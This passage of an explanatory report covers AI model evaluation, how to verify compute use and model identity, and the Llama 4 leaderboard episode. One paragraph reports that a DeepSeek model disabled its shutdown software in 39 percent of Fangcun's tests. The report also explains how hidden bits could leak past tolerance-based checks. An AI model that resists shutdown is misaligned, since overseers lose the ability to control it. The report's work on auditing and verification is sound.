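The eight-month figure for V4 Pro comes from CAISI's estimate that its ability was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI used a statistical method developed for school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability into a score on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

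In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches models only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science test, which suggests it was running the model properly, but V4 Pro did worse on several tests DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI says it finalized its list of tests before seeing the results. Readers can't verify this, but CAISI could prove it next time by publishing a hash of the list beforehand.

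### Is the American lead a convenient finding?

The September 2025 announcement gave readers good reason to suspect that politics had influenced the evaluation. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for foreign influence in them. Two months before the announcement, a U.S. Senate letter (2025) had warned Lutnick about DeepSeek's security. The plan's instructions explain why CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives, but a neutral evaluator would probably have tested for other governments' narratives too.

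CAISI's later findings follow the political line less closely, which suggests that the agency does not write only what Lutnick wants. He had said that DeepSeek trailed far behind, and the announcement listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. Seven months later, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable US model on most tests, by up to 53 percent. In July it described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and measured a shorter lag than it had for V4 Pro.

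The setup still affects the comparison. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. In the GLM-5.2 study, it tested resistance to misuse with the American developers' full safeguards on, but without any extra filters that Z.ai runs on its own service. For the ability tests, it used versions of the American models that lack some of those safeguards and aren't available to the public. CAISI discloses both choices, and each suits the question it was meant to answer. But both favour the American models if a reader wants to compare the services that ordinary customers use.

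Critics of the V4 Pro study focused on secrecy. According to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), nobody can reproduce the results because two of the nine benchmarks are closed, and the gaps are largest on those two. This is partly wrong. The largest gap, 71 percent for GPT-5.5 against 32 percent for V4 Pro, is on a set of cyber challenges that CAISI describes as public, although it estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. The closed benchmarks have the next two largest gaps, about 33 points each. On the other six, V4 Pro was at most seven points behind.

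Closed tests prevent developers from training their models on the questions. But CAISI wrote the closed software test and keeps it private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tasks happen to suit American models. The other closed test belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside organisation, and V4 Pro was well behind on it too. That makes it less likely that CAISI produced the gap by writing favourable questions.

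The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's results with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company. The Decoder interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while the index showed a roughly constant one. They may both be right, because a gap can be measured in points or in months. If China stays eight months behind while progress speeds up everywhere, the gap in points grows. In its text, CAISI reports only a lead of roughly eight months.

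Comparisons between countries can also confuse the gap between countries with the gap between open-weight and closed models. The strongest Chinese models in CAISI's studies were open-weight, while the strongest American ones were closed, so part of the lag may reflect that difference rather than nationality. An estimate that compares open with closed models worldwide would not test CAISI's figure for China.

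### Whom a government institute depends on

DeepSeek did not choose or pay CAISI, and could not deny it access to weights that anyone can download. CAISI would score very well on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for control over the auditor. But that scale measures independence from the audited party, and CAISI's ties are to DeepSeek's rivals. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also contains the bureau that enforces the chip controls, and the department has promised to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

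CAISI also depends more on American companies than on Chinese ones. To measure what a closed model can do with its safeguards off, CAISI needs a version that only the developer can supply, and OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to provide one for a future study. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it would have to stop doing so to deny CAISI similar access.

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar problem because it is part of the British government and relies on developers' cooperation to test closed models before release. Britain has less at stake in the contest between American and Chinese developers, so its institute offers a useful second opinion, though not a fully independent one. NIST has announced joint work by the two institutes, and CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, the British institute's software. If Inspect mishandled the output of a certain kind of model, both institutes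 could make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

In autumn 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun said that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

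The Chinese state newspaper Global Times began its article, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, with the model's "substantial safety improvements" and quoted Fangcun's chief executive as saying that the problems were not specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun did report improvements, so the difference was one of emphasis, much as with Lutnick's statement about CAISI's work. A Chinese group would take a larger risk by publishing what its government wanted kept quiet, and outsiders can't tell whether Fangcun held anything back.

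Fangcun used DeepSeek's public online service, while CAISI had run downloaded weights. The online service is closer to what customers use, but DeepSeek controls which model answers. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release the model until 17 October. The early tests may have covered older versions for comparison, but an outsider cannot be sure.

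## Proposals for compute records that the operator cannot rewrite

Arithmetic alone could not show whether DeepSeek had trained its model for longer than it reported. The company's logs might settle the question, but the company keeps them and could have edited them. Several groups of researchers have proposed systems that would record a data centre's work as it happens, in a form the operator could not change afterwards. An outsider could then check samples of the record without seeing the models, code or customer data behind it. Nobody has built a complete system, though researchers tested some of the parts in 2026.

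One of the most detailed designs is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that the operator is a state that will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. Such a state is easier to guard against than one that attacks openly, because a single failed attempt can expose it.

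### One request, from the log to the verdict

Suppose state A has promised that a data centre will run only models on an agreed list, and state B wants to check. A customer asks the chatbot there to summarise a contract, and the model writes an answer of 600 tokens. The check might go as follows, in steps drawn mainly from the working paper and from Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*:

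1. The operator logs which model answered, on what type of chip and with which software. It adds a short fingerprint of the numbers that the model computed just before its answer, and sends B a hash of the whole entry.
2. A network tap, a device on the cable between the servers and the outside world, hashes everything that passes. It sends B the hashes and nothing else. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
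3. Weeks later, B picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data and the matching log entries into a sealed room of computers inside its own data centre. The computers confirm that the data still produces the same hashes. Then they run the declared model on the customer's request again and compare the results.
5. B learns that the sample passed, or which hashes failed. It sees neither the contract nor the model.

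B already holds the hashes when it chooses records, so the operator can't correct the chosen ones first. The operator also can't keep honest records only for the requests B will pick, because it doesn't know which those are. The tap helps reveal omissions. If the operator left a request out of its log before hashing the log, the hash would still be valid, but the tap would have hashed the answer as it crossed the cable.

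If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to judge, because the log may be false or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya's working paper proposes that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves the procedure to others. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

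### How many records to check

Sampling records works like testing a random selection of servers in a warehouse. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1 percent false and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The chance falls quickly when fewer records are false:

| False records | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
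|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If an operator falsifies a fraction p of its records, a verifier needs about 3/p random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are about as likely to find a false record among ten million as among a hundred thousand, if the same fraction is false. An operator that falsifies 0.1 percent of its records has a 26 percent chance of being caught in one day if the verifier makes 300 checks a day, and a 95 percent chance over ten days.

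Sampling can catch violations that take up a noticeable share of the work. The working paper's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.01 percent of those requests would still be 1.7 million. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single forbidden conversation. It should catch a hidden training run that used a tenth of the fleet, but only if the verifier samples by amount of computing. If it samples by number of entries, one huge job might be a single entry among millions of short chats.

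The formula also assumes that each check is a separate draw. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 sampled requests would give a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record if 0.1 percent were false. But that sample consists of 50 batches of 64 requests that the chips processed together. If the operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 separate draws, and the chance would be about 5 percent. Drawing each of the 3,200 requests from a different batch would avoid the problem.

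### When two honest runs disagree

The re-run is useful only if repeating an honestly reported computation gives the same result, and AI models often seem to give different results. The cause is rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at each step, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip performs a huge number of these additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing at once.

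The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-search software, found that changing the batch size moved results by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers, while repeating exactly the same run changed nothing. With one 8-bit format, the difference reached 0.03. In a chatbot, even a small difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

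A verifier can set a tolerance by repeating honest work many times, measuring how far the results differ, and accepting any difference within that range. A tight tolerance causes false alarms. If one honest check in 10,000 fails, an audit of 3,000 records has a 26 percent chance of at least one false accusation. A loose tolerance lets a cheating operator send out information hidden in small variations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an existing tolerance-based check would still let through about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full load and that the operator controls every answer, but the leak would still be far larger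 than any other expected to remain in the paper's design.

The alternative is to remove the differences. In Cankaya's tests, results matched bit for bit once five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact model, in the number format used to run it
- the way the operator had split the work between chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in the batch

Results matched even across different physical chips at different cloud companies, except for a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. For all other programs, if the operator logs the five conditions, the verifier has no reason to allow a tolerance. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the extra record is one whole number per step.

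Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how an Nvidia chip will round. For four types of chip, it reproduced every intermediate number he compared in one kind of block from a 4-billion-parameter model. A verifier could therefore repeat the work without owning the same hardware, and a false statement about the chip or software would usually show up as a mismatch in the last digits.

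These results cover running a model. Training is harder to reproduce exactly because some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so an operator would have to use alternatives that fix the order. Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer these alternatives, partly because they make training easier to reproduce. But nobody has shown the same exact match for a large training run, and a verifier would need one to check most claims about compute limits.

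### Signed receipts from secure hardware

The designs differ mainly in which equipment the two sides would have to trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record the work and sign a receipt for it. Software could combine receipts from thousands of chips into one claim, for example that training a certain model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Opening the enclosure would erase the key that signs the receipts and could permanently disable the chip.

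FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as check them. States could configure the chips to stop a training run that exceeds a limit, or to require approval from several governments before a run starts. For many claims, FlexHEG would also need no traffic recorder or sealed room, because the receipt would come from hardware that monitored the work.

The proposal requires both sides to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that make them. To support that trust, it suggests publishing the designs, monitoring the factories, and taking some finished devices apart to check whether they match the designs. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them.

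Cankaya's working paper advises the field to stop trying to build processors that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout intact and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers also spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for checking nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Taking sample chips apart would catch cruder changes. Still, this history makes FlexHEG look better suited to a government checking its own companies than to one superpower checking another. According to the FlexHEG proposal, less secure versions could help with domestic regulation.

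FlexHEG is still only a proposal. Some of Nvidia's chips can already encrypt data and sign statements about their software, but as of April 2025 those features did not yet cover jobs running on several chips at once. The authors are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and the full version to take several years.

### Several overlapping layers

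Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, so that none of them has to be relied on alone: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could detect violations by itself if fully developed. If each independently caught a given violation half the time, at least one would catch it 98 percent of the time.

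These methods would not be fully independent. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they collect, so a fault in that cluster would weaken both. A government that can frighten potential whistleblowers can also frighten interviewees. Still, an operator would have to defeat several quite different methods, and the ones that depend on people need no new technology.

When the proposal appeared in July 2025, its sensor layer was largely untested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since measured how well one sensor works. He clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted work, here answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It was given no examples of AI training.

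Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of readings from a separate recording of permitted work would exceed it. The alarm started only when three out of five consecutive readings were above the threshold, so that single odd readings would not trigger it. The monitor caught all 188 training sessions hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

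That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A real monitor would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone. The test model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts its disguise to the detector.

The recording of permitted work also needs protection, because the verifier has to make it on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly runs forbidden work during the recording, the monitor can later fail to detect the same kind of work, with no sign of a fault. The verifier would need to supervise the recording closely and later test the monitor with known forbidden work, though some simple tests of this kind would not reveal the problem.

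### Recording the traffic without a shared chip

The network tap raises the same problem of trust as the camera relays in Iraq, because one side's equipment sits inside the other's building. Cankaya and colleagues avoid it with optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that copy a beam of light. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends out, and the operator computes the same hashes from its own stored traffic. If the copy matches the operator's hashes, the processor has sent only the expected hashes and no customer data.

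The operator's equipment then forwards the hashes at fixed times, so that their timing can't carry a message. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that nobody altered the hashes. Both sides inspect the glass and the cables, but neither has to trust a processor that the other made.

The tap must also overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that neither side controls. To generate these numbers, each side chooses a number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes arrive, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number wouldn't match the hash it sent.

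In the sealed room, Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three sets do the same check, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The sets would have to come from different suppliers, because computers with shared parts can share a flaw. Some of the heavy computation can run on AI chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so the chip cannot copy it.

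This design relies on the data centre's physical security instead of on trusted chips. It fails if information can leave by another route, such as a radio signal, the power lines or an employee who carries it out. The working paper therefore proposes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, sensors for suspicious signals, and random inspections of the equipment.

| Design | What both sides must trust | What people have built or measured | What exists only on paper |
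|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and their factories | Encryption and signed statements in some existing chips | The full device, and receipts for work spread over many chips |
| Six layers | Depends on the layer: the chip maker, jointly vetted devices, or staff who will talk | Chip security features; a power sensor on one chip; whistleblower schemes in other fields | Taps and sensors working together at a whole data centre |
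| Traffic recording | Glass splitters, cables, walls and guards | Similar taps in financial markets; exact re-runs of parts of a small model | The complete tap, the sealed room and their defences |

The financial precedent is the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 specialised devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. Other engineers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their device in software, at about 39 megabits a second.

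The three designs could work together. Baker and colleagues treat FlexHEG as one form of network tap, and a traffic recorder would fit into the same layer. For two rival states that wanted a system soon, traffic recording looks like the most promising addition to whistleblowers and intelligence, because engineers could add it to existing data centres. It suits chatbots better than training, because during training most data moves between chips inside the building and never reaches a tap at the edge. Taps on those faster internal links might capture it, but nobody has yet shown that they would work at the necessary speed and cost.

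### Adding up the declared work

If the samples all pass, the declared work was probably real, but the chips may have done other work too. Compute accounting is meant to catch that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum that a cloud company would calculate for each customer:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, and an operator can easily understate it. For example, suppose a job occupied 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for ten days. At a declared utilisation of 20 percent, the job needed about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If a re-run shows that the same job can reach 40 percent, it could have finished in five days, which leaves 120,000 chip-hours unexplained. The operator may have run the job badly, so the gap justifies questions but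 doesn't prove a violation.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a verifier can convert a data centre's electricity use into a rough FLOP figure. The verifier can also fill a machine's spare memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it at short notice. If the machine answers fast enough, it must still hold the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Cankaya's working paper estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their disks.

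None of these checks covers a data centre that the state never declared. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and every hash at the declared site would still be correct. A customer can exploit a similar gap by dividing a job between several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that the companies share information.

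To find hidden sites, a verifier has to track the chips. The FlexHEG proposal calls for monitoring the relevant chip factories and entering every powerful AI chip in an international register. An agreement also has to define which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations. The register would also miss chips made before it began, and Baker and colleagues would rely mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for those.

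### Keeping the operator's secrets

An operator might refuse any of these proposals for fear of leaking its models or its customers' data. Under the traffic-recording design, the verifier outside the building receives only hashes, and no customer data leaves, even in encrypted form. Hashes can still leak information if each one covers very little data. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match.

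Cankaya and colleagues propose covering more text with each hash, which makes the text harder to guess from the hash. They assume that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given token, and that one specialised chip can try 5 × 10²⁰ combinations a month. On these assumptions, the chip could guess almost any sequence shorter than seven tokens within a month, but a ten-token sequence would take it about 160 million years.

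The sealed room is a greater risk because computers that the verifier controls handle the real data there. The operator sees every result before it leaves, and the result is usually just a pass. But one of the verifier's computers could leak one bit of information by failing on purpose. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on failures, and concedes that even a few leaked bits could matter for a room like this.

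Cryptography might eventually make the room unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator produces a mathematical certificate that a calculation gave the claimed result, without revealing anything else about the calculation. One published system needs about 800 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. By the working paper's arithmetic, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. However, these proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

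Some objections concern power more than secrecy. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hold back innovation and put too much information in too few hands. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt most companies and universities. The FlexHEG proposal would require several states to approve any rule that the chips enforce. It also argues that a version without enforcement would give governments no new coercive power, since a determined state can already watch its data centres. This second argument is weaker, because a government might watch far more if every chip came with the equipment.

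### What it would cost

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 percent. Re-running the samples should take little computation. The 3,200 requests in his example need about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three server processors could perform in a day. He expects imitating a chip's rounding to multiply this work by at least ten.

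Storage costs more. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each with about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing a year of that traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 large hard drives, and cost about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost, and expect that compression and less wasteful formatting could reduce the storage cost many times over.

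The €22.5 million covers only the drives. It excludes the servers, electricity and backup copies they need, and the guards, inspections and shielding on which the design depends. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the tap in a few months, but they haven't estimated the cost of securing a full-sized site.

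## Is the deployed model the one that was described?

Most of the recording systems in the last section have not been built. For now, someone who pays for an AI service sees its name and its answers, and has to trust that the model is the one whose test results they have read. An episode at Meta in April 2025 showed that the model tested and the model provided can differ even when nobody has falsified a result.

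On 5 April Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to the site ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns these votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

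The score belonged to "an experimental chat version" that the public couldn't download. Three days later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reports second-hand that when LMArena tested the downloadable version, it did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

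Meta had used the word "experimental" both in the announcement and in the model's name on the leaderboard. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions, but that the leaderboard carried no warning that the result didn't apply to the free model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was in a position to know, but he was leaving on bad terms to start his own company.

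The votes were genuine and unaltered, so they were good evidence about the experimental version, but readers lacked evidence of whether it was the same as the version they could download. If a hash of the tested weights had been published, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have computed its hash and seen that the two differed. But a leaderboard operator who reaches a model only through the developer's servers has to trust the developer to report the correct hash.

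### Comparing a service with the published weights

Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. They can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by running a smaller model under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can detect such changes from the answers alone.

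A model chooses its words partly at random, so comparing single answers would show little. Gao and colleagues gave a service and a reference copy of the model the same 25 extracts from Wikipedia and asked each for about ten continuations of every extract. They then lined up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where the text matched. Let a be the average number of matches between two reference answers, b the average between two of the service's answers, and c the average between one of each. The distance between the service and the reference is then:

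distance = a + b − 2c

If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If a and b are both 12 but c is only 9, the distance is 6. To see whether chance could explain that, the researchers draw both sets of answers from the reference copy many times and record how often the distance reaches 6.

In trials with known changes such as quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75 percent of swaps between the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Serving the smaller version in place of the larger one would save a dishonest provider a lot of money.

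In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They counted an endpoint as failing only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the common 16-bit version. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test shows a difference but not its cause. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but its answers were also unusually repetitive, and a setting that made the model less random could have caused that. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect their answers. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization and still passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper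 discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication. The researchers released their code and a million sample answers, so others can repeat the analysis, but nobody can retest the services as they were in 2024.

### Catching a provider that substitutes only some answers

A dishonest provider might recognise an odd test prompt and send it to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem and proposes a test that uses ordinary prompts, each sent only once. The auditor ranks the service's answer among answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the genuine model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to get any rank.

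The provider could also send only a tenth of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. That is harder to detect because honest providers differ too. They choose how random the answers are (the temperature), discourage repetition to different degrees, and add hidden instructions called system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to separate the two kinds of difference:

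1. They run each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising each token is, using −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.
2. They subtract the surprise that the model would produce on average, add up the differences over the whole answer and divide by their standard deviation. Answers from the claimed model should mostly score between −2 and 2.
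3. They pick the temperature that brings the total score for all the answers closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer together.
4. They count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the service if there are more than honest settings would plausibly produce. For 200 everyday requests to the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five.

The table shows how often this caught a provider that replaced 10 percent of its answers, when customers used the provider's default settings.

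| Claimed model | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | over 99% | over 99% |

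The fourth row shows a serious gap. Even when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7 percent of the time. This may be because the platform's default settings make its answers less random and therefore less surprising, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one AI chip. Across 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. Testing that endpoint every month would have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the results were independent. An auditor should therefore repeat the test before accusing a provider. Repeating it wouldn't help an honest provider that adds its own system prompt, since the test flagged one such endpoint in 79 percent of audits with short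 answers and 99 percent with long ones.

The researchers judged whether providers were honest from their documentation and a short test of their settings. If one of the 26 was quietly substituting a few answers, its clean result would be counted as correct when the test had missed the substitution. Mei and colleagues report that the two earlier tests caught no substitution under the same conditions, but they had adapted those tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

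### Resellers of closed models

An auditor can't run a local copy of GPT-5 or Gemini, because their developers keep the weights secret. To check a reseller, the auditor has to compare its service with the developer's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to such models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They identified 17 of them, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

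The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers to a few crafted questions, and three more were unusually far from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that passing once does not show that a service will keep using the same model. They chose popular services, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14. Still, some of the 187 papers may attribute results to a model that did not produce them.

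*KBF* (2026) looks for wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly to questions at the edge of its knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms. The controls also compared each reference service with itself, which is easier than comparing it with an honest reseller that uses different settings.

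For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) proposes comparing which software tools a model chooses, because a provider's system prompt can change the model's wording so much that tests based on text wrongly flag honest providers. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a system prompt might also change the choice of tools, which is plausible because a system prompt can include instructions about which tools to prefer.

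None of this helps much when the service being checked is the developer's own. An outsider can save its answers and later use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with new ones. That would show whether the service had changed, but not whether it ran the described model in the first place.

### Records of the model's internal values

A cooperating provider can make the check much stronger by saving, with each answer, a compact record of some of the thousands of internal numbers the model computes for every token. A verifier who has the weights can later run the prompt and answer through the model, recompute those numbers and compare them with the record. A cheaper model would have produced different numbers even if it wrote the same answer. Recomputing the numbers takes less time than writing the answer did, because the verifier already has all the words and can process them together.

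An ordinary hash would be a poor record of these numbers, because even a rounding difference between honest runs would change it. TOPLOC, one of the 2025 methods that Mei and colleagues cite, uses a locality-sensitive hash. This gives similar codes for similar inputs, so the verifier can accept a close match. DiFR, another method from that year, is also meant to work despite differences between honest runs. Someone still has to decide how close a match must be, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and undetected cheating that Cankaya describes for re-execution.

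The verifier needs the weights, so a developer of closed models would have to trust the verifier with them or allow the check only on secure computers. A successful check shows only that a certain set of weights produced the answer. A customer may also want to know how those weights did on a safety test.

### Tying a test score to one model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, link the test and the answer by running both in trusted execution environments, which they call enclaves. Suppose a developer wants customers to know that its secret model passed a regulator's safety test:

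1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. An enclave starts up with public software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement of which software it is running. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log. A signed statement ties the score to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. Neither side sees the other's material.
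4. When the model goes into service, it runs in a new enclave. That enclave computes the model's hash and shuts down if it doesn't match the one in the log.
5. A customer checks the new enclave's statement and sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signature that ties it to the question, the model's hash and the test score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can take this proof to the regulator.

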